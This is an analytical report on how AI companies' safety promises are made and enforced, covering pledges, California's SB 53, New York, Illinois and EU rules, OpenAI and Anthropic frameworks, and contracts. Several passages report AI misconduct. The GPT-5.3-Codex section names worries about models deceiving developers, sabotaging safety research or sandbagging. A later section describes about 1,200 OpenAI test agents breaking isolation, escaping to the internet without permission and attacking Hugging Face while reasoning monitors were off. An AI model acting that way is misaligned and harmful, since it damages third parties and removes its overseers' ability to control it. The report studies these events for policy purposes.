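The scores are little evidence that companies break vague promises more often than precise ones. One very vague sentence of the pledge commits the companies "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. The companies passed 55% of the time on these four indicators, slightly above the overall average. Only four of the 16 companies passed on the much more precise promise to give access to model weights only to people whose jobs require it.

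These results depend heavily on how strict the team made each criterion. Twelve companies received a pass for safety research, where publishing some research or tools was enough. Two received a pass for trust and safety teams, where a company had to name the team and show that it had enough resources or authority. The pledge is equally vague about both promises, so the difference comes mostly from the criteria. The team also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta received a pass for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

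Precisely worded pledges can also be scored wrongly. In the pledge, companies promise to set up rewards for reporting flaws "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", which pay people for finding security holes. The study scored these as two separate indicators, so a company that did only one had kept its promise but scored 50%. If either is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept this commitment, and the average score rises from 34% to 50%.

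Vague promises are harder to score, and Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of their disagreements. It is still unclear whether companies also keep vague promises less often, because Wang and colleagues had to invent a standard before they could score anything. A company's own interest seems to predict the results better than the precision of the promise does. All 16 companies describe what their models can do, which helps to sell them, but most don't publish how their models performed on tests for weapons knowledge, which would not help sales.

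### When a voluntary promise can restrain a race

Even a perfectly worded pledge may fail if a company can win by breaking it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models this problem mathematically as a race between two companies for a large prize. A safe company pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe company saves the money and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but with probability *p* has a disaster and loses everything it gained. Over time, companies copy the strategies that earn the most.

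Suppose that *s* is 1.5. If both companies are unsafe, they reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as if both were safe, but they keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. If we ignore the small costs and earnings along the way, the pair does better when both are unsafe than when both are safe if 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is more than 1, that is, if *p* is below 33%.

A single company is tempted to race even at much higher values of *p*. Suppose it thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. By racing, it would win the whole prize from a safe rival and split it with an unsafe one, for an average of three-quarters of the prize. By playing safe, it would split the prize with a safe rival and get nothing against an unsafe one, for an average of a quarter. If racing is 1.5 times as fast, it remains the better choice until 1.5 × 0.75 × (1 − *p*) falls to 0.25, at a *p* of about 78%. Between 33% and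 78%, both companies would be better off if both were safe, but each is tempted to race. If racing is *s* times as fast, these limits are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*).

A regulator could punish all unsafe conduct. In the model, this helps when the risk is moderate, but it can also suppress worthwhile risk-taking when the risk is low, and early in a technology's life nobody knows how high the risk is. Han and colleagues instead let each company choose whether to promise safety, and punishment applies only to companies that promise and then cheat. In their simulations, companies facing low risk declined to promise and raced openly. At moderate risk, most companies promised, kept their word and punished cheats. At high risk, companies acted safely without any agreement.

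This works partly because the promise is conditional. A company that has offered to be safe races anyway if its rival refuses to promise, so refusing brings no head start. It also works because punishment slows cheats down. In one version, a cheat drops from speed 1.5 to 0.5, while the company that punishes it drops from 1 to 0.7 and is then the faster of the two. If punishing a cheat brings the honest company to a complete stop, some cheats survive. When a government does the punishing instead, the honest company loses no speed, and the simulations gave similar results.

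In Han and colleagues' model, if there is no punishment, a signatory that cheats moves at a speed of 1.5, compared with 1 for an honest signatory, and wins the prize. They call sanctions essential to their result, so it does not support pledges that lack them. However, they suggest that damage to a company's public reputation might serve as the punishment.

The model also assumes that the other side can detect a breach, which is rarely true of AI companies' internal testing. It has only two racers, and adding more eliminates the range in which self-interest alone leads to safety. Most importantly, a disaster in the model hurts only the company that caused it, and letting companies opt out of safety is much harder to defend when other people bear the losses. If a disaster also cost the public ten times the value of the prize, the range in which racing is best for everyone would shrink from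 risks below 33% to risks below about 3%.

### The 2026 accord, for and against

The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argued for the accord in October 2026. It said that companies can adapt their controls as models change, without waiting for new legislation. Outside auditors may find a weak process before it harms anyone, and if something does go wrong, their reports can help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. Because companies choose their own auditors, the government doesn't need a licensing system, which could be slow and restrictive. The Federal Trade Commission might also act against a company that breaks its public promise.

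The same article lists serious gaps: nobody has said who decides whether controls are "robust", what the government may do to a company that falls short, or what happens if a new developer never signs. Cato worries that this vagueness could let the government punish companies arbitrarily, while critics of the industry worry that nobody will punish them at all. Trump called the accord "morally binding" but said the companies "have to self-police", and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* observed that the accord doesn't specify how or when anyone would deal with a breach. Judged by the Han model, this omission is the accord's main weakness.

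Letting companies choose their auditors is reasonable while few organisations know how to do the audits. But an audit is weak evidence of care if the company can pick a lenient auditor or replace a strict one. Publishing the auditor's name, what it had access to and what it found would reduce this problem without a licensing system.

By December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both let in outside evaluators, as the third layer calls for. The accord deserves little credit for this, since Amodei and Altman had promised it 17 days before the signing. It may even have done some harm by giving OpenAI a looser standard to cite than Altman's promise. The accord could achieve more at Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI if it leads them to accept auditors they would otherwise have refused, but it set no deadline for appointing them.

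After studying the 2023 pledge, Wang and colleagues recommended that signatories publish a report within about six months on what they had done about each commitment. For the 2026 accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027. Anthropic already keeps a web page that lists its voluntary commitments alongside its actions on them, so the work is manageable. The other signatories could do the same without waiting for the government to ask.

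## Frameworks that the law requires companies to follow

Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to seek a fine from a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework, whereas a company that breaks a joint pledge usually risks only complaints. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages the gravest risks. The law does not tell companies how to make their models safe.

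### How SB 53 makes a company's own text binding

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and had revenue above $500 million the year before. It requires them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime largely on its own, or escaping human control.

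The framework has to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the company's internal use of its models, but the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for lawmakers, *SB 53* (2025), explains that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. A company could probably meet the requirement on outside testing by writing that it does none.

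A company that doesn't follow its own published framework violates the law, as does one that fails to publish a required document or report a serious incident. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case, so a customer, competitor or watchdog group that spots a breach can only report or publicise it.

The company can change its framework without anyone's approval, even to weaken a safeguard. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could relax a rule on 1 March, release a model under the relaxed rule on 2 March and tell the public on 31 March. The publication requirement is still an improvement on unannounced changes, because the company eventually has to give its reasons.

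SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, and whether the company follows its framework. The ban extends beyond official documents, so if a chief executive speaking for the company posts that it tests every model for weapons risks when it does not, the post could be a violation. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The ban complements the duty to follow the framework, since an honest promise does not become a false statement if the company later breaks it.

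Some of the disputes described earlier would have been easier to settle under SB 53. A large developer must now publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new model, so it can't wait three weeks, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use. Google could still have pointed to an exception for models shared mainly for development or evaluation, but it would have had trouble showing that this was its main reason for giving a model to all its free users.

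Outsiders cannot see most breaches, so the law gives some employees a way to report them. A company may not punish employees responsible for managing serious safety risks for reporting a violation to the Attorney General, and a large developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of how they assess the risks from using their own models internally, but these summaries stay confidential.

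Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. According to the committee's analysis, lawmakers tried to satisfy opponents by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, and narrowing several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

### California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Amendments that brought it close to SB 53 became law on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

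The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Its Code of Practice sets out in detail how they can do so. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
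| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Lower threshold; regulators can add smaller models |
| Framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow, with more detail | Publish and follow | The Code calls for one, with a public summary where needed |
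| Outside checks | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Same | Yearly independent audit | Not required by the Act; the Code calls for outside tests, with exceptions |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | Deadlines depend on severity |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General and a financial services office | Attorney General | European Commission |
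| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three state laws share much of their wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that together they amount to a national standard in practice. But small differences in wording could matter. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk topic, which leaves less room for generalities than California's "approaches". A company that doesn't want to report on internal use every three months also needs the regulator to agree to a different schedule in New York, while in California it can set any reasonable schedule itself.

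New York, like California, lowered its penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut both maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Illinois chose the same lower figures, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes that an office in New York's Department of Financial Services will share enforcement with the Attorney General.

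Illinois does the most to improve the chance of catching a breach. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates the signed one, bars a company and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. The company can pay for the audit but can't make the payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, reports whether the company has "substantially complied", and explains any material departures. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which the White House accord doesn't require. As under the accord, though, the auditor measures the company against a standard that the company wrote.

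The EU's rules depend less on what companies choose to promise. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the EU's rules cover more models than any US state law and a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

The leading companies had voluntary frameworks before these laws existed. They could have designated these as their legal frameworks, but OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a second document instead.

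OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to meet both SB 53 and the EU's Code. OpenAI said the framework applies "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework's approach to particular legal duties. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors whether OpenAI's nonprofit still controls the company, examined the omissions and called the new framework a watered-down version of the old one. The table compares the main clauses.

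| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Halting development | OpenAI will halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards | No such rule; a model "is not deployed" while its risks exceed acceptable levels |
| Third-party tests | OpenAI will work with outside testers if it decides that a release warrants it and good testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts |
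| Internal models | Covers models that only staff use | Covers released models and, "in some cases", internal ones that might evade oversight |
| Judging the risk | The Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient | The group's recommendations inform OpenAI's reasons for accepting a risk |
| Changes | The group recommends them and OpenAI's leaders decide | Legal staff oversee them, two board-level bodies see the material ones, and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days |

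The most important difference is that the newer document omits the older one's rule to stop development when a model reaches the Critical level. In the newer document, OpenAI sorts cyber risks into three tiers, and the third closely matches the Critical level that Astra later reached. OpenAI wrote that a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development", which could imply that other models may not be. But the Attorney General would have to argue from that implication, because only the older document states the duty explicitly.

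The two frameworks differ less on third-party tests than the words "will" and "may" suggest. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to use outside testers only if it decides they are needed, so it could avoid them without breaking the promise. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it doesn't promise to use them. OpenAI also uses "may" where a reader would expect a duty, as when it writes that it "may also conduct a retrospective" after a safety incident.

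The newer document is stronger in some respects. It covers harmful manipulation, though OpenAI calls its work on that risk exploratory. OpenAI also commits to deciding every six months whether the risk report on its most capable models needs an update. Its duty to explain material changes publicly is now enforceable, so it would face legal risk if it let this document go out of date, as it seems to have done with the Preparedness Framework.

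OpenAI says it keeps two texts because the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power. The framework covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while California's law starts at 50 people or $1 billion. A single document using both definitions would be harder to read and revise.

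Critics suspect that OpenAI kept its stronger promises out of the text that California can enforce. Not For Private Gain argues that the gap casts serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to the practices it left out. For the halt, the critics' explanation is more convincing than OpenAI's. Different definitions can explain why OpenAI needed a second document. But both documents define the danger this rule covers in nearly the same way, so the definitions don't explain why OpenAI left out a rule it could have added in one sentence.

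An outsider can reasonably infer from this that OpenAI wanted to be able to depart from the promise without going to court, and should trust the promise less than the clauses that OpenAI allowed to become binding. This doesn't prove that OpenAI plans to break the promise, because any company's lawyers would advise against accepting a legal duty that the law does not demand, particularly one as vague as halting until safeguards "would meet a Critical standard".

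The law may still apply in some ways to a promise that a company leaves out of its compliance framework. The ban on false statements covers what OpenAI says about its current safety practices in the Preparedness Framework. The Attorney General might also argue that the Preparedness Framework, the older document, is itself binding. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, which fits both documents, and OpenAI wrote that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices". OpenAI would answer that it has named the newer document as its framework under SB 53. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

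### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published its compliance framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and uses tiers of capability to judge models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and sets out what the company thinks best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

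Anthropic has a sound reason for this division. A company may hesitate to try a new safeguard if a failed experiment could lead to a lawsuit, and it can experiment under a voluntary policy instead. Anthropic also supported SB 53, which several industry groups opposed. A company planning to mislead the public about its safety practices would have been less likely to support the bill.

But the division also limits the law's effect. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies can't "quietly" abandon their commitments once models become more capable or competition intensifies. About eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It did so openly and gave its reasons. Still, the policy is voluntary, and the law did not clearly protect commitments in it. Even if the commitment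 had been in the compliance framework, SB 53 would have required Anthropic only to publish the change and a justification, which it did anyway.

The compliance framework is therefore the best starting point for readers who want to know what either company has bound itself to do. The law adds little to the credibility of a promise that appears only in the voluntary document.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

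The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, before OpenAI had published its separate compliance framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software that Altman said was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework.

At this level, that framework called for special safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes. The concern was that a model skilled at hacking might deceive its developer, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. Because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law as well as its own commitment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

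OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the Midas Project had misread it. In the system card released with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had said that the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, based on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

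The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not show the model lacked this autonomy, because an older and weaker OpenAI model already led public tests of how well AI systems complete tasks on their own. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group whose sister organisation sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

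OpenAI's rule makes sense as a safety policy. A model that can find security flaws but loses track of its work after a few minutes is less likely to escape control than one that can work alone for days. But OpenAI published the condition together with the first model that benefited from it. Under SB 53, OpenAI could simply have amended the framework and published the new text with its reasons within 30 days. Instead, it called the condition a clarification, which avoided admitting that it had changed anything.

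Ambiguity is also a limited defence, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers false or misleading statements, not a company's failure to follow its framework. A court would have to decide what the text required, even if OpenAI had sincerely read it another way. If the text allowed both readings, the court might accept OpenAI's. That would reward vague drafting, because unclear rules would give a company more ways to comply.

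The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. In September, Not For Private Gain still reported only that some people had claimed a violation. As of December 2026, no official finding on the release, for or against OpenAI, appears to have been made public. This could mean that the Attorney General saw no breach, was still investigating or had more urgent cases.

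Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it follows the current version and is honest about it. The same allegation would be harder to make today, because OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework promises "appropriate" safeguards without specifying which ones apply to each tier.

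### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law

Five months later, an incident exposed a different gap. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models, using about 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate from one another. But from 12 May, agents communicated on an improvised message board inside the company. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". When agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed its tests three days later.

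The agents then got back onto the internet without permission, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Over one weekend they ran code on its servers, stole internal credentials and copied private software. OpenAI's monitors, which read the reasoning that models write out as they work, were not running on these tests. About a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and gone to the police, OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. It announced this on 21 July.

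The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" helps to explain why. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over it counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but would generally involve dozens of casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the attack came close to meeting these criteria.

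The fourth part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must markedly increase catastrophic risk and must not occur in a test designed to provoke it. This part might have applied, since the agents escaped their controls during a test of hacking rather than deception. OpenAI called the incident a potential loss-of-control "warning shot". But the Attorney General would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, and exploiting a security flaw isn't necessarily deception. New York and Illinois use the same four-part definition, so their 72-hour deadline would probably not help in a similar case.

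A case based on OpenAI's framework would also be difficult. OpenAI wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that it runs models in isolated environments with restricted access to the outside. It did have such environments, but they failed. A company can follow its framework and still have an accident that the precautions described there were supposed to prevent.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had lobbied against a year earlier. It proposed requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger security requirements throughout development.

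Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could form a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself had warned of such costs when it opposed state rules. Kimura added that the protections might still be necessary. The moat objection is also weaker if the new duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

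OpenAI deserves some credit for requesting a change that would have brought incidents like its own under the law. But a company risks little by asking for a law in the last days of a legislative session, when lawmakers may not have time to act. OpenAI could have made the request more convincing by promising to monitor its models in this way whether or not the law changed. According to The Next Web, it had not said whether it would.

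### What the fines can deter

The earlier condition for keeping a promise was that the chance of enforcement, multiplied by the loss, must exceed the gain from a breach. Suppose again that a company can earn an extra $200 million by skipping promised tests and releasing a model early. If the fine is its only loss, the chance of enforcement has to be greater than

gain from the breach ÷ fine.

The table applies this to the maximum fines. The gain and the revenue figures are invented.

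| Rule | Maximum fine | Chance of enforcement needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Impossible, since even certain enforcement recovers 0.5% of the gain |
| SB 53, 400 violations | $400 million | 50% |
| New York or Illinois, one repeat violation | $3 million | Impossible |
| EU, company with $5 billion in revenue | $150 million | Impossible |
| EU, company with $20 billion in revenue | $600 million | 33% |
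| EU, company with $50 billion in revenue | $1.5 billion | 13% |

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for a single violation can't deter a breach worth this much. If the chance of enforcement is one in three, the fine deters only breaches that would gain the company less than about $333,000. The Attorney General could try to count each day or each misleading statement as a separate violation, but even 60 violations would raise the maximum to only $60 million.

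The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's revenue, but the gain from releasing a model early probably does too. The maximum of 3% of annual revenue is about 11 days of sales. If a breach would bring in 1% of annual revenue, the company would need to face about a 33% chance of the maximum fine to be deterred. If it would bring in more than 3%, the breach would be profitable even if the fine were certain. The Commission would have to prove a breach of the Act itself, and it could impose less than the maximum. But it can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost the company far more than 11 days of sales.

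A company that violates the law usually loses more than the fine. If the violation gains it $200 million and the chance of enforcement is one in three, the total loss has to exceed $600 million to outweigh the gain. The fine under SB 53 is $1 million for a single violation, so the rest would have to come from customers who leave, staff who resign, or lawsuits and new laws that follow an official finding. That finding is probably the law's main contribution, because a court's judgment would be much harder to dismiss than The Midas Project's allegation, which was easy for OpenAI to dispute.

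Raising the fine would help only if companies did not respond by promising less. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that it will break a particular promise in the coming year and pay the maximum fine. If the maximum is $1 million, the promise costs the company $50,000 a year on average. If the maximum is $600 million, the promise costs $30 million a year on average, and the company has a strong reason to remove it from its compliance framework. Lawmakers who want larger fines therefore also need to set minimum contents for the framework, such as a rule on when development must stop.

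Better detection has less of this drawback when the company intends to keep its promise. Suppose an audit raises the chance of detecting a breach from 20% to 80%, and regulators act on half of the breaches detected. The chance of enforcement then rises from 10% to 40%. With a $1 million fine, the expected penalty rises from $100,000 to $400,000, which is still trivial beside a $200 million gain from the breach. With a $600 million fine, it rises from $60 million to $240 million, enough to make the breach unprofitable. From 2028, the Commission will be able to read the audit reports that Illinois requires companies to publish, so a breach that costs a company $1 million in Illinois could also give the Commission grounds to investigate the company in Europe.

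## Contracts, settlements and the law on misleading statements

A safety promise can have legal force even where no AI law applies. If a company puts the promise in a contract or settlement, the other party can sue if the company breaks it. If a company misleads customers or investors about safety, they or a regulator may be able to sue under laws that long predate AI. The table shows who can enforce each kind of promise and how much of it outsiders can read.

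| Route | Who can enforce it | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring agreements | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | The main terms, but not the internal contracts that carry them out |
| Charter of a public benefit corporation | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The charter |
| Military contract | The government and the company | Whatever excerpts they release |
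| Consumer protection law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and some private plaintiffs | The company's statements and most court filings |
| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission and investors | Prospectuses and later company reports |

### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and in 2024 it planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object because they supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

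Under pressure from both states, OpenAI instead created a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and left the nonprofit in control of it. In October 2025, OpenAI accepted conditions from each state, and neither state objected to the restructuring.

The most unusual condition in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is that directors of OpenAI's for-profit company must consider only the mission on "safety and security issues" and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. Company directors normally consider how a decision would affect profits. Suppose a two-month delay would cost OpenAI $500 million in sales but give it time to fix a model's safeguards. The directors may consider whether the delay would serve humanity, but may not count the lost sales against it.

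This rule removes one reason for releasing a model but leaves others. A director could argue that humanity benefits from having the model sooner. A director could also argue that a delay would harm the mission by reducing the nonprofit's wealth, which depends on the company. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put the nonprofit's stake at about 26%, then worth $130 billion, and by September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion. If a delay cut the company's value by 1%, the nonprofit would have about $2 billion less to give away.

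The rule also applies only to directors, while employees make most day-to-day safety decisions. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests three days after agents had crashed a server. If nobody took that decision to the board, no director had to apply the rule.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but may attend the company's board meetings. OpenAI also agreed that the nonprofit and the company would sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions.

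Critics doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against this view. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no resistance.

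Kolter said this under oath, but outsiders don't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about. His description would fit a two-day delay to finish paperwork as well as a two-month delay to fix a serious flaw. The committee also existed before the restructuring, so some of the delays may not have resulted from the agreement.

OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, though California is entitled to a copy. It also has not said which decisions count as "safety and security". Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, made up of part-time directors, has its own staff, and could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization"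 and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", even though the nonprofit's committee can overrule the company on safety.

OpenAI must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, so the first was probably due by late October 2026. It had published none by September, when Not For Private Gain listed what the report should cover, including the committee's role in the events before the Hugging Face attack. The agreement does not specify any of these topics, so OpenAI could meet the requirement with a report that contains little about safety.

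OpenAI has kept a more precise promise. It agreed to add, within a year, a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company, calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. That is a fair objection to the terms of the agreement, which OpenAI met.

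The agreement is a much stronger form of commitment than a safety framework. OpenAI cannot end it without California's written consent, and either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court. The nonprofit must also give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission or give up control. But the agreement sets no fine for a breach, so California would have to ask a judge for a remedy.

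California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after an investigation, announced in September, into the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the Attorney General's office said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about such attacks. The state's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, so no court has yet tested the restructuring agreement.

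### What a charter adds

A company's charter can also contain a promise about safety. Anthropic's charter commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Lévesque 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, but it has no charitable parent and did not have to negotiate its structure with an attorney general.

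Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to do this on safety questions. Courts will generally accept directors' balancing decisions if the directors were informed, had no personal interest and did not act irrationally.

Only shareholders can sue over this balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In a company worth $500 billion, 2% would cost $10 billion. Anthropic's listing on Nasdaq therefore made its charter much easier to enforce, but people who own no shares still can't sue.

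### Limits on military use

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept every lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei announced the refusal on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. Altman wrote that the agreement reflected the principles of banning domestic mass surveillance and keeping humans responsible for the use of force.

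The two companies had described similar limits, but the limits in the contract language OpenAI released were narrower than Altman's summary suggested. The contract language allowed the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes". It barred the system from directing autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. The Pentagon's policy calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. Someone who read only Altman's post might have expected a ban that was not in the contract language.

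The first excerpts also tied the limits on surveillance to existing law, which permits some monitoring that many people would call mass surveillance, such as analysing personal data bought from brokers. After criticism, OpenAI announced in early March that it had added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. This was an improvement, although the word "intentional" leaves room for argument about data collected for another purpose.

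OpenAI had a reasonable case for its approach. It said the contract referred to laws and policies as they stood at the time, so later changes would not loosen the limits. It would also run the models on its own cloud systems, keep control of its safeguards and involve its own security-cleared staff. A technical safeguard can stop a forbidden use before it happens, whereas a contract clause works only if someone discovers the breach.

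Outsiders could verify very little of this. They had only excerpts, and a definition or exception elsewhere in a contract can change what a clause means. They also could not see how the military used the models, since much of the work is classified. Anthropic's contract was not public, so they could not check Amodei's statement that its military contracts had never included the two disputed uses. It is not known whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the Pentagon contract, which Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose.

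Only the parties can enforce such a contract. If the Pentagon broke a limit, OpenAI could object or end the agreement, but it would risk losing a large customer. The Pentagon's response to Anthropic's refusal also showed how much pressure a government can apply to a supplier. The Cato Institute cites that dispute as evidence that officials could abuse a broad power to punish AI companies. Even a sincere company may therefore find it hard to enforce a public promise to restrict its most powerful customer.

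### When a broken promise is deceptive

The FTC, the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

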